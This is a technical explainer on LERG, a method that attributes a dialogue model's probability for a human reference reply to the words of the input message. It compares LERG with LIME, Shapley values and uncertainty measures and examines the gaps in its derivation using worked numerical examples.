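# Explaining a text generator by the probability it gives to one reference reply

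## How a text generator scores a reply, and how input words are given credit

A dialogue model is a program that takes a message in ordinary language and produces a reply. Nobody writes down the rules such a model follows, so researchers have built methods that trace an output back to parts of the input. These methods usually assign each part of the input a number, called an attribution, that measures how much that part contributed to some chosen quantity.

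Many attribution methods were developed for classifiers, models that pick from a short list of labels. The quantity to explain is easy to identify for these models, but not for a dialogue model. In *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) proposed LERG, a method that explains the probability the model gives to one human-written reply. The reason for choosing this probability depends on what a text generator computes and what attribution methods need as a starting point.

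### A probability for every possible reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

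Those single steps are enough to fix the probability of any complete reply. Write x for the message and y for a reply made of the tokens y_1 to y_N. The chain rule of probability multiplies the steps together:

`P(y|x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × P(y_N | x, y_1, …, y_N-1)`

The probability of a reply y given an input x is `P(y|x) = product over j of P(y_j | x, y_<j)`, where `y_<j` stands for the reply's tokens before position j. A special token marks the end of a reply and has a probability like any other token, so "Good" and "Good, thanks" are separate replies with separate probabilities.

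Doing this for every string of tokens would give the output distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible replies to one input. This distribution is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings that are ten tokens long. But computing the probability of any single reply takes little compute.

### Generating a reply versus scoring one

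To generate a reply, a program picks a first token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it picks the end marker. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same reply every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that text made this way tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems use sampling, which picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after the probabilities are adjusted to make very unlikely tokens even rarer. The resulting reply (the model's own reply) is one draw from the output distribution, and a second run may well give a different one.

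To score an existing reply, the program feeds it to the model token by token and records the probability the model gives to each actual next token, whether or not the model would have picked it. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same procedure as a part of training called teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct preceding tokens at each step rather than its own guesses. Since the program doesn't pick any tokens, scoring involves no randomness, and the same reply to the same message gets the same score each time.

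In this example with invented numbers, the message is "How are you today?" and the reply to score is "Fine thank you". The example omits the end marker to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Probability, given the message and the earlier tokens | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| thank | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| you | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| Whole reply | 0.04 | −3.219 |

The calculation uses "Fine" as the first token even if the model would usually have chosen "Good", with a probability of, say, 0.40. The 0.50 for "thank" is its probability after "Fine". The three probabilities multiply to 0.04, and their logarithms add up to −3.219, the log probability of the reply. Researchers mostly work with this sum because products of many small numbers soon become too small to handle.

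Each extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below one, which lowers its log probability, so long replies look improbable just for being long. Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, here exp(3.219 / 3), or about 2.92. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. A six-token reply that repeated the same run of probabilities would have a probability of only 0.0016, but its perplexity would still be 2.92. Lower perplexity means that the text is more expected. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, because their token counts differ.

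A model can score any text, whoever wrote it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores text that the models generated. For the sampled replies, the experimenters ran each prompt 500 times and kept the most frequent response. They then fed its tokens back through the model to get their log probabilities, without sampling again.

### Credit for words in a classifier

In a classifier, the quantity to explain is the probability of one class. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, write it f(x) and explain each class separately when there are several. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of posts it had not trained on, but it had learned to use message headers. For one post, the words given credit included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do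 with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

The method that exposed this is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It deletes a random selection of words from the text, which gives a perturbed input, and records the deletion as a row of ones and zeros: z_i is 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it has gone. It runs the classifier on the perturbed input and notes the probability of the class. After many such runs it fits a linear model that predicts the probability from the ones and zeros, with more weight on the perturbed inputs that stay close to the original. In symbols, with x′ for a perturbed input and M for the number of words:

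`choose φ_0, …, φ_M to minimise the sum over all x′ of π(x′) × [ f(x′) − (φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_M z_M) ]²`

`where π(x′) = exp( −D(x, x′)² / σ² )`

D is a distance between the two texts, and σ sets how fast the weight falls off with distance. The coefficient φ_i is the attribution of word i. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words can have a nonzero coefficient, because a list of several hundred coefficients is not a useful explanation for a human reader.

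The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, recounts, Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to value a player's prospects in a game. For attribution the players are words and the payoff is the probability of the class. The value of a word is its average added value over all subsets S of the other words:

`φ_i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with word i) − f(S) ]`

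|S| is the number of words in S. The factor with the factorials looks worse than it is. Shuffle the words into a random order and put them into the text one at a time: the factor is the chance that exactly the words in S arrive before word i.

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier gives the review "not good" a 0.2 probability of being positive. It gives 0.5 to an empty text, 0.4 to "not" alone and 0.9 to "good" alone. Adding "not" changes the probability by −0.1 when the text is empty and by −0.7 when it already contains "good". The Shapley value of "not" is the equally weighted average of these changes, −0.4. For "good", the changes are +0.4 and −0.2, so its Shapley value is +0.1. The two values sum to −0.3, which is the change in probability from the empty text to the full review.

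LIME can give a different answer from the same four numbers. If its closeness weights are so steep that the empty text hardly counts, the fit runs through the other three points and gives "not" −0.7 and "good" −0.2. "Good" then counts against a positive verdict, which is correct in the narrow sense that deleting it from "not good" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, but few readers would interpret the number that way. The constant φ_0 comes out at 1.1, which is too large to be a probability.

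Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the relation between the two methods exact. Both describe the model's output as a constant plus one term per word. Within that family, they proved, only the Shapley values have all of three properties:

- The constant and the attributions add up to the model's actual output.
- A word that is absent from the input gets no credit.
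- If the model changes so that a word's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever other words are present, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's weights are chosen by judgement and can violate the first or third property. Lundberg and Lee also derived the only weighting under which LIME's regression returns the Shapley values.

Calculating the Shapley value exactly takes a lot of computation, because a message of 20 words has more than a million subsets and each additional word doubles that number. In practice, people average over a random sample of subsets.

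### Many good replies to one message

Both formulas need a single number f for every perturbed input, but it doesn't have to be a class probability. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME's steps to language model prompts, deleting whole sentences where Ribeiro and colleagues deleted words, and treats how that number is extracted as the critical difference between its variants. A classifier outputs such a number directly, whereas a text generator outputs text. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) says LIME and Shapley-based methods are hard to apply to text generators because the space of outputs is unbounded and generating a new output for each perturbed input is expensive.

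Sampling a new reply also introduces chance. If a program deletes a word, samples a new reply and gets a different one, the difference may come from the deletion or from the sampling. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the guarantees behind the Shapley value assume a model that returns the same output for the same input, which a sampling language model does not do. Only some of their ways of applying the Shapley value to such models keep the guarantees.

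Under the chain rule, each token of a reply is an output at one step and an input at the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est". If only the prompt can receive credit, it goes to "black". Each result is a correct answer to a different question. On 120 factual questions put to one model, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the credit for the next token and the question received 25%. In Nguyen's scheme, an analyst who wants to know how the prompt affects a whole reply holds the reply fixed, explains log P(y|x), and gives credit only to the words of the prompt. Any test of the result should re-score the original reply, because generating a new one would change what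 is being explained.

That still leaves open which reply to hold fixed. Tuan and colleagues observe that "How are you today?" has many good answers, depending on the speaker's mood, situation and social skills. Dialogue researchers call this the one-to-many problem. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) illustrate it with an emergency call in which someone reports a break-in. The recorded reply is "When was this break-in?", but "Is anyone hurt or injured?" and "I will send someone right away" would do just as well. They had crowd workers write four more replies for each of 6,740 conversation openings. In a sample of 100 openings, raters judged 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. So there is little reason to think the reply in the dataset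 is better than others people could have given.

Some of this variety is only in wording. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, distinguish replies that differ in wording from replies that differ in meaning. "A heavy downpour is happening" and "There's a strong rainfall occurring" share almost no words but mean the same thing. But when Lee and colleagues gave five language models a conversation that broke off at "discount tickets on a honeymoon package in...", the replies differed in meaning, naming the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii.

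Machine translation also allows many good outputs for one input, but most words of a translation correspond to words of the source, and an explanation can use those correspondences. Replies mostly lack them. Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, ran a standard word-alignment tool over Twitter posts and their replies and kept only the links found in both directions. They got an average of 1.7 links per pair, against 14 for pairs of French and English sentences. Part of the gap must come from length, since a tweet then had at most 140 characters and the French and English came from news commentary, but fewer than two links per exchange is still very little to base an explanation on.

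A message and its reply are still connected. Ritter and colleagues also searched their 1.3 million conversations for pairs of phrases that occur together more often than chance would predict, and "how are you" with "i 'm good" was among the twenty strongest pairs. Tuan and colleagues use the example of "How are you today?" answered by "Good. Thank you for asking." No word in the reply translates a word in the message, but "Good" answers "How are you".

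## Why use the probability of one human reply as certainty

Of the many replies that would suit a message, Tuan and colleagues hold fixed the one that a person gave in the dataset. This is the reference reply. LERG does not have the model generate anything. It scores the reference reply given the full message, scores it again with some of the message's words removed, and credits a word according to how much the probability falls without it. In the authors' terms, the model is "estimating the certainty to predict the human response". The certainty is the probability P_θ(y|x), where y is the reference reply, x is the message and θ stands for the model's parameters. The logarithm of this probability is the reference likelihood, and the certainty change compares it with the same logarithm for a perturbed input x′:

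`certainty change = log P_θ(y|x) − log P_θ(y|x′)`

The argument for this choice has three premises:

1. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length.
2. A generated reply is only one sample from the output distribution, and errors accumulate in it as the model generates it.
3. The dataset holds one reply per message, so the reply follows deterministically from the message, and its probability in the data, P(y|x), is 1.

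Tuan and colleagues conclude that an explanation should account for P_θ, the probability the model gives to the human reply. P_θ is usually tiny and is easy to confuse with P, which describes the data and equals 1 by assumption.

### The number of possible replies

The number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, so a researcher can't list them all. But sampling twenty of them still gives a rough picture of the distribution.

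Statistical theory gives a stronger reason for this choice than Tuan and colleagues gave. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if only the true probabilities earn the best average grade. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out that the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome is the only strictly proper rule that depends on that probability alone. Other rules, such as the Brier score, need a sum over every possible text. To grade whole replies with a strictly proper rule without listing every possible reply, one therefore has to use the reference likelihood. Tuan and colleagues also maximized this likelihood when they trained their models.

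An accurate model is guaranteed the best score only on average, over many outcomes. Suppose that half of all people answer "How are you?" with "Good" and half with "Tired". An accurate model gives each answer 0.5, and a lopsided one gives "Good" 0.9 and "Tired" 0.1. If the dataset happens to contain "Good", the lopsided model gets the better score, −0.105 against −0.693. Averaged over both answers, the lopsided model scores −1.204 and the accurate model still scores −0.693. This averaging happens in training, which covers tens of thousands of replies, but not in an explanation of one reply.

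### Errors in generated replies

Scoring any fixed reply avoids the randomness of sampling, whether a human or the model wrote it. An analyst could have the model generate one reply and score that same reply under every perturbed input, and the results would be just as repeatable as LERG's. The preference for a human reply therefore has to rest on the claim about accumulating errors.

In training, a model always continues text that people wrote, but when it generates a reply it continues its own text, so one error could lead to more. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and they disagree about how much harm it does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that the loss of performance was limited and did not grow as the preceding text got longer, and that the models could recover from a bad start. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) compares the number of errors in generated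 text with the number expected if errors did not accumulate, and reports that they do accumulate.

It also reports that perplexity fails to capture the accumulation of errors. This matters for LERG because perplexity is the reference likelihood in another form. Scoring a human reply keeps the model's errors out of the explanation, but an analyst can't use that score to find out why a chatbot went wrong at its twentieth word. A reply that contains errors by the standard of human conversation is still an accurate record of what the model does.

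### One reply per message

The third premise is nearly true of DailyDialog, the collection of about 13,000 short conversations on everyday topics that Tuan and colleagues used to train and test their models. In *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019) counted 72,000 distinct utterances in it that received a reply. Of these, 60,000 had only one reply, and the remaining one in six had more than one. The utterances with the most varied replies tended to be short, generic and frequent.

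The dataset mostly has one reply per message because hardly any message occurs twice. A message that occurs once can have only one recorded reply, however many others would have suited it. Exact repeats should be even rarer when the input is a whole dialogue history, as in Tuan and colleagues' description of the task.

Researchers have easily collected more replies to the same conversation. The four extra replies per conversation that Gupta and colleagues collected fit nearly as well as the originals. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) presents a dataset with five relevant replies for each of 19,071 conversations, and acknowledges that a conversation can have far more. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues used part of that dataset in *What Comes Next?* (2023) to compare dialogue with translation, text simplification and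 story writing. Human texts varied most in dialogue, where many pairs of replies to the same conversation had no words in common. The comparison probably overstates somewhat how much more dialogue varies, because some annotators wrote several replies each and could make them different on purpose.

Giulianelli and colleagues also describe the case of no variability, where a distribution puts all its probability on one text. Assuming P(y|x) = 1 treats dialogue as this case, although they found dialogue to be highly variable.

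The derivation of LERG treats the one human reply as certain, which gives every other reply a weight of zero and reduces a sum over replies to one term. The scoring itself doesn't need this assumption. A program could score each of five human replies in turn and produce five explanations, which might well differ. But if the assumption fails, so does the justification for treating one of these as the explanation of the model's prediction. The method's code repository, *LERG*, describes the purpose as explaining "why a conditional text generation model will predict a text". The method only measures how the words of a message raise or lower the probability of one given reply, which the model might never produce.

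### What "certainty" means here

Several other quantities are also called certainty or confidence. An example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) shows how most of them differ. A model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Suppose the human reply in the dataset is "It's Paris".

| Quantity | Value | What it describes |
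|---|---|---|
| Certainty in LERG's sense | 0.4 | The human reply, in its exact wording |
| Confidence in the model's most likely reply | 0.5 | "Paris", in its exact wording |
| Probability of the meaning | 0.9 | Every wording that names Paris |
| Entropy | 0.94 | The spread over all wordings |
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | The spread over all meanings |

None of these numbers would change if the capital of France were London.

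Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, reserve "uncertainty" for the spread of the whole output distribution, which depends only on the input. "Confidence" depends on both the input and a particular reply, and its simplest measure is that reply's probability. LERG's certainty uses the same formula as this measure of confidence, but applies it to text the model did not write. Tuan and colleagues also call it "uncertainty estimation", though it doesn't measure uncertainty in Lin and colleagues' sense. If the human reply is "It's Paris", a model that gives "London" a probability of 0.99 has almost no uncertainty about its answer, but its certainty in LERG's sense is below 0.01.

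A single text can measure a model's uncertainty if it is the model's most likely output. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) derived such a measure from a scoring rule that depends only on the most likely output, "rather than an arbitrary one", and they approximate that output with greedy decoding. A reply from a dataset is arbitrary by this standard, because it need not be the one the model is most likely to produce.

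More recent work applies the same calculation to the model's own replies. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (2026) divides the log probability of a sampled answer by its length and calls the result "self-certainty". Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use the same name for a different formula, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on a few candidates for the next token, regardless of which one it then picks.

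Certainty in any of these senses also differs from the probability of being correct. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures on five models with mathematics and science questions. The measures were better at indicating which questions a model would tend to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, they separated right from wrong answers at close to chance level. Correctness rarely applies in dialogue, because "Good, thanks" can't be a right or wrong answer to "How are you?" in the way "Paris" can be to the question about France.

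Calibration is a property of many predictions, so the probability of a single reference reply cannot show whether a model is calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right, for example, on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. The researchers found good calibration in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Both training a model to follow instructions with reinforcement learning and having it reason step by step before answering broke this calibration.

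Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, measures uncertainty over meanings. Their program samples several replies and uses a smaller language model to judge which of them imply each other in both directions. It treats those as one meaning c, adds up their probabilities, and computes

`SE(x) = − sum over meanings c of P(c|x) × log P(c|x)`

In the France example, merging "Paris" with "It's Paris" lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33. On 300 answers that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand, the smaller model correctly classified whether answers had the same meaning 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, later used the measure to detect confabulations, or answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

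Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently. In an example from *Semantic Energy* (2025), a model gives five incorrect answers with the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the measure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Wrong answers had a higher average semantic entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the measure scored 0.58 at detecting wrong answers, where guessing scores 0.5.

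Semantic entropy would not be a simple replacement for LERG's certainty in dialogue either. A good model should be able to answer "How are you today?" with many different meanings, so high semantic entropy there does not indicate a problem. Lin and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, asking what uncertainty means in practice when a question is open-ended.

### How small the probabilities are

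Tuan and colleagues report a test perplexity of 12.35 for one of their two models, a fine-tuned version of GPT. A ten-token reply with exactly that perplexity has the probability

`12.35^−10 = exp(−10 × ln 12.35) = exp(−25.14) ≈ 1.2 × 10^−11`

or about one in 83 billion. Their other model, a fine-tuned version of the dialogue model DialoGPT, has a perplexity of 11.83, which gives 1.9 × 10^−11. At a perplexity of 12.35, a five-token reply comes to 3.5 × 10^−6 and a twenty-token reply to 1.5 × 10^−22. Ten tokens is not unusually long, as the relevant replies in the 2020 dataset average about ten words.

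We can learn very little from a probability this small by itself. Even a model that matched human conversation perfectly would give most individual replies a tiny probability, because so many wordings are acceptable, so a low probability does not mean that the reply is odd or the model poor. Nobody could check the probability directly either, since that would take hundreds of billions of people answering the same message.

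The method therefore relies on relative change. Suppose deleting one word from the message lowers the reply's probability from 1.2 × 10^−11 to 1.2 × 10^−12. The absolute drop is negligible, but the probability is ten times smaller, the certainty change is 2.30, and the perplexity rises from 12.35 to about 15.5.

Tuan and colleagues also compare relative changes because, among the individual tokens of a reply, one with a high probability has further to fall, so a deletion can seem to affect it most for that reason alone. Suppose deleting a word lowers one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 and another's from 0.02 to 0.002. The absolute drop is larger for the likely token (0.1 against 0.018), but the log probabilities fall by 0.12 and 2.30, so the unlikely token is clearly the one that depends on the deleted word.

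Relative change also has a flaw, because it doesn't depend on how likely the reply was to begin with. A fall from 0.4 to 0.04 and a fall from 4 × 10^−11 to 4 × 10^−12 give the same certainty change. A user would notice the first fall, because a reply that used to come up in two conversations out of five would now come up in one out of 25. Nobody would notice the second, because the reply almost never came up in the first place.

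### The practical gains

In exchange, Tuan and colleagues get a number that is repeatable and takes little compute. Every token of the reference reply is given in advance, so a GPT-type model can compute all their probabilities in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network over the text. Generating a reply takes a further step for each token. Tuan and colleagues used 1,000 perturbations for each message and ran everything on one graphics card. Computing semantic entropy for that many perturbed inputs, with ten sampled replies each, would require generating 10,000 replies and then comparing their meanings. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists these repeated runs and the additional model for comparing meanings as the requirements of such methods.

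The reference likelihood is also differentiable with respect to the numerical vectors that represent the input words, so an analyst can use its gradient to calculate how sensitive it is to each vector. A sampled reply has no such gradient because its tokens can't change gradually. LERG deletes whole words instead of using the gradient, but one of the methods that Tuan and colleagues compare it with does use it.

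The program needs the model's token probabilities for a text someone else supplies. Lin and colleagues point out that many language models are available only through services that return text without these probabilities.

Perplexity can mislead when two models split the same reply into different numbers of tokens. Suppose that both give a reply the log probability −25.14, but one splits it into ten tokens and the other into twelve. Their perplexities are 12.35 and 8.1, although they predict the reply equally well. Zhou and colleagues found that when a word consists of several tokens, models are more certain about the later tokens than about the first, which may explain why finer splitting makes a model look better. Comparing the total log probability of the whole text avoids this problem.

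Differences in length matter when comparing replies. Kuhn and colleagues interpret dividing by length as an assumption that longer texts are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which holds only in some settings. This issue doesn't arise within a single explanation, because the change in certainty is between two values for the same reply.

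## From a change in probability to a score for each pair of words

The certainty change is one number for a whole reply. Tuan and colleagues wanted to know which words of the message influence which words of the reply, so LERG fills in a table, Φ, with a row for each of the M message words and a column for each of the N reply tokens. The entry Φ_ij is the attribution of message word i for reply token j. For the message "How are you today" and the reply "Fine thank you", the table has four rows and three columns.

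The log probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so the certainty change splits into one change per reply token:

`log P_θ(y|x) − log P_θ(y|x′) = sum over j of [ log P_θ(y_j|x, y_<j) − log P_θ(y_j|x′, y_<j) ]`

The last step is to divide each token's change in probability among the message words. LERG has two variants that do this. LERG_L resembles LIME, and LERG_S resembles the Shapley value. Tuan and colleagues derive both from a measure of distance between probability distributions. The derivation has several gaps, but most of them matter little for LERG_S, which makes sense without the derivation.

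### From a divergence to one log ratio

The derivation starts from a rule for finding the reply token that a perturbed input affects most. This is the position in the reply where the model's next-token probabilities move furthest. To measure how far they move, Tuan and colleagues choose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions p and q:

`D(p‖q) = sum over v of p(v) × log[ p(v) / q(v) ]`

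The index v runs over the vocabulary, p is the distribution given the perturbed input, and q is the distribution given the full message. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose "Fine" has probability 0.10 given the full message and all other tokens together have 0.90, and deleting "are" changes these to 0.02 and 0.98. If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.02 × log 0.2 + 0.98 × log 1.089, or about 0.051.

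Tuan and colleagues don't calculate this sum. They write that they have only one point of the distribution, because they explain only the probability of the reference reply. So they restate the divergence in terms of joint probabilities, P_θ(x′, y_≤j), which cover the perturbed input together with the reply up to token j. Then they use their assumption that the human reply has a probability of 1 in the data. It lets them replace the factor in front of the logarithm with π(x′|x), the probability of drawing the perturbed input x′. Every other reply drops out of the sum, which leaves an average log ratio:

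`D ≈ average over x′ of log[ P_θ(x′, y_≤j) / P_θ(x, y_≤j) ]`

This is no longer a divergence, because it can be negative. A true divergence can't be, but only because the same p appears in front of the logarithm and inside it. After the replacement, the factor in front comes from the data and the perturbations, while the one inside still comes from the model. For "Fine" alone, the log ratio is log(0.02 / 0.10) = −1.61. This makes sense as a signed change, and unlike the divergence, it shows whether the deletion made the token less or more likely. Read as a distance, it would wrongly rank "Fine" behind a token that the deletion doesn't affect, whose log ratio is 0.

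Tuan and colleagues could also have used the probabilities of tokens other than the reference token. Nobody can list every possible reply, but the rule they started from needs only the next-token probabilities at each position of the reference reply, and the model computes those for the whole vocabulary whenever it scores the reply. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) compares several attribution methods, including context length probing, which measures this divergence over the vocabulary. Looking only at the reference token is therefore a choice, and it can be a reasonable one for an analyst who wants to explain that reply in particular.

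### Joint and conditional probabilities

The derivation and the algorithm also use different probabilities. By the chain rule, the joint probability in the derivation contains several parts:

`log P_θ(x′, y_≤j) = log P_θ(x′) + log P_θ(y_1|x′) + … + log P_θ(y_j|x′, y_<j)`

It includes terms for the plausibility of the perturbed message as text and for every earlier token of the reply. The algorithm uses only the last term, the conditional probability of token j.

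Suppose again that deleting "are" lowers the probability of "Fine" from 0.10 to 0.02, and that the probabilities of "thank" and "you" don't change. The conditional log ratios are −1.61, 0 and 0. Each of the three joint log ratios would include the −1.61, plus a penalty because "How you today" is odd English.

Tuan and colleagues switch from joint to conditional probabilities in the last line of the derivation without giving a reason. The switch is an improvement, because only the conditional changes add up to the certainty change of the whole reply. But it means that the derivation doesn't justify the algorithm, which instead follows from the chain rule in one step.

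### LERG_L: a linear fit to a ratio

LERG_L fits a linear model to each column of the table, as LIME does for one class:

`choose Φ_1j, …, Φ_Mj to minimise the sum over x′ of [ P_θ(y_j|x′, y_<j) / P_θ(y_j|x, y_<j) − (Φ_1j z_1 + … + Φ_Mj z_M) ]²`

As before, z_i indicates whether word i is still in the message. The only change from Tuan and colleagues' version of LIME is dividing by the token's original probability, which turns absolute changes into relative ones.

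LERG_L divides by the original probability of token j, which is the same for every perturbed input. Dividing all the targets of a least-squares fit by one number divides all the best-fitting weights by that number too. A fully optimised LERG_L therefore ranks the message words within a column exactly as LIME does on the same perturbed inputs. The two methods can differ only when someone compares columns or adds them up.

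The derivation calls for the logarithm of the ratio. Tuan and colleagues drop it because the logarithm is an increasing function and so keeps everything in the same order. That is true of single ratios, but a fitted weight depends on sums of ratios, and taking logarithms can change which of two sums is larger. Take an invented message of three words, a, b and c, and one reply token:

| Words left in the message | Share of the token's original probability | Logarithm |
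|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| a and c | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| b | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| b and c | 0.50 | −0.69 |

If all eight combinations of words count equally, the weight of a minus the weight of b is half the difference between the two sums, whatever the other four values are. For the ratios, this is (0.91 − 0.70) / 2, so a's weight is larger by 0.105. For the logarithms, it is (−4.71 + 2.30) / 2, so b's weight is larger by 1.20. An analyst would have to keep the logarithm to get the order implied by the derivation.

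### LERG_S: an average difference of logarithms

LERG_S keeps the logarithm and needs no fitting. For each message word i, the program does the following:

1. It draws a perturbed input x′ that lacks word i.
2. It scores the reference reply given x′, puts word i back, and scores the reply again.
3. For each reply token, it subtracts the log probability without the word from the log probability with it.
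4. It repeats this for m perturbed inputs and averages the differences.

`Φ_ij = (1/m) × sum over x′ of [ log P_θ(y_j|x′ with word i, y_<j) − log P_θ(y_j|x′, y_<j) ]`

For example, putting "are" back into "How you today" might raise the probability of "Fine" from 0.02 to 0.10, and putting it back into "you today" might raise it from 0.02 to 0.04. The differences in log probability are 1.61 and 0.69, so with these two draws the score for the pair "are" and "Fine" is their average, 1.15. The same runs also give the scores for "thank" and "you". The variant is a sampled Shapley value with log probabilities as the payoff, which fits its name in the code repository, "LERG_SHAP_log".

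Tuan and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that some set of weights reproduces the log ratio exactly for every perturbed input. As written, this assumption would require the weights in each column to sum to zero, because the ratio for the full message is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Adding a constant to the equation removes this requirement. The constant cancels when LERG_S takes differences, so the formula still holds.

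A more serious problem is that the weights can be exact only if a word has the same effect whatever other words are present. In the example, "are" has an effect of 1.61 in one context and 0.69 in another, so its score is an average of unequal effects and depends on how often the program draws each context.

### Whether the scores add up

Tuan and colleagues propose three properties that an explanation of a reply should have, and present proofs that LERG has them. One of these, which they call unbiased approximation, is that all the entries of the table should add up to approximately log P(y|x) − log P(y), where P(y) is the probability of the reply with no message.

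LERG_L doesn't have this property. It fits a ratio that equals 1 for the full message, so when the fit is good, each column sums to about 1 and the whole table sums to about N, no matter how much the message raises the probability of the reply. The proof uses the formula of LERG_S.

For LERG_S, the property depends on the weights in the average. Suppose a message has three words, a, b and c. Compared with the empty message, the log probability of the reply rises by 2 with a alone, 1 with b alone, 0 with c alone, 6 with a and b, 2 with a and c, 1 with b and c, and 8 with all three. The scores should therefore sum to 8.

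| Word | Added to nothing | Added to one other word | Added to both other words | Shapley weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 5 (to b), 2 (to c) | 7 | 25/6 | 4 |
| b | 1 | 4 (to a), 1 (to c) | 6 | 19/6 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 0 (to a), 0 (to b) | 2 | 4/6 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 3 | | 15 | 8 | 7.5 |

The Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. They always give the right sum because they correspond to adding the words in a random order. In any order, the steps lead from the empty message to the full one and add up to 8, so the average steps for each word also add up to 8. Equal weights of 1/4 don't correspond to any such sequence of steps.

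Game theorists call the version that weights all subsets equally the Banzhaf value. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains that the Shapley value instead gives equal weight to each subset size. Among values that average a player's contributions in this way, only Shapley values always add up to the exact total. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to using such values to explain AI models, lists adding up to the total as the one classical principle that the Banzhaf value violates.

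Tuan and colleagues leave it unclear which weights LERG_S uses. They present the Shapley weights as background, but with a small error: they divide by the number of words minus one instead of the number of words, which is how many different sizes a subset of the other words can have. As a result, their probabilities for the subsets in the three-word example sum to 1.5 instead of 1. Tuan (2024), in *Achieving Human-like Chatbots from Reasoning and Optimization Perspectives*, a dissertation that includes LERG, repeats the formula and the rest of the derivation almost unchanged. Tuan and colleagues' algorithm refers only to a perturbation distribution π. In their experiments, they pair LERG_S with a version of the Shapley value without the weights, which they dropped on the intuition that not every permutation of words should exist in natural language.

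Under either set of weights, another rule in the experiments stops the scores from adding up to the required total, except by coincidence. To avoid inputs that look too little like real text, Tuan and colleagues changed at most half the words of a message. So for a message of two or more words, the program never calculates P(y), the reply's probability with no message. If P(y) were ten thousand times smaller, the required total would rise by 9.2 but every score would stay the same. In a three-word message, the rule allows only one word to be deleted, so a, b and c would score 7, 6 and 2, which add up to 15, nearly twice the correct total.

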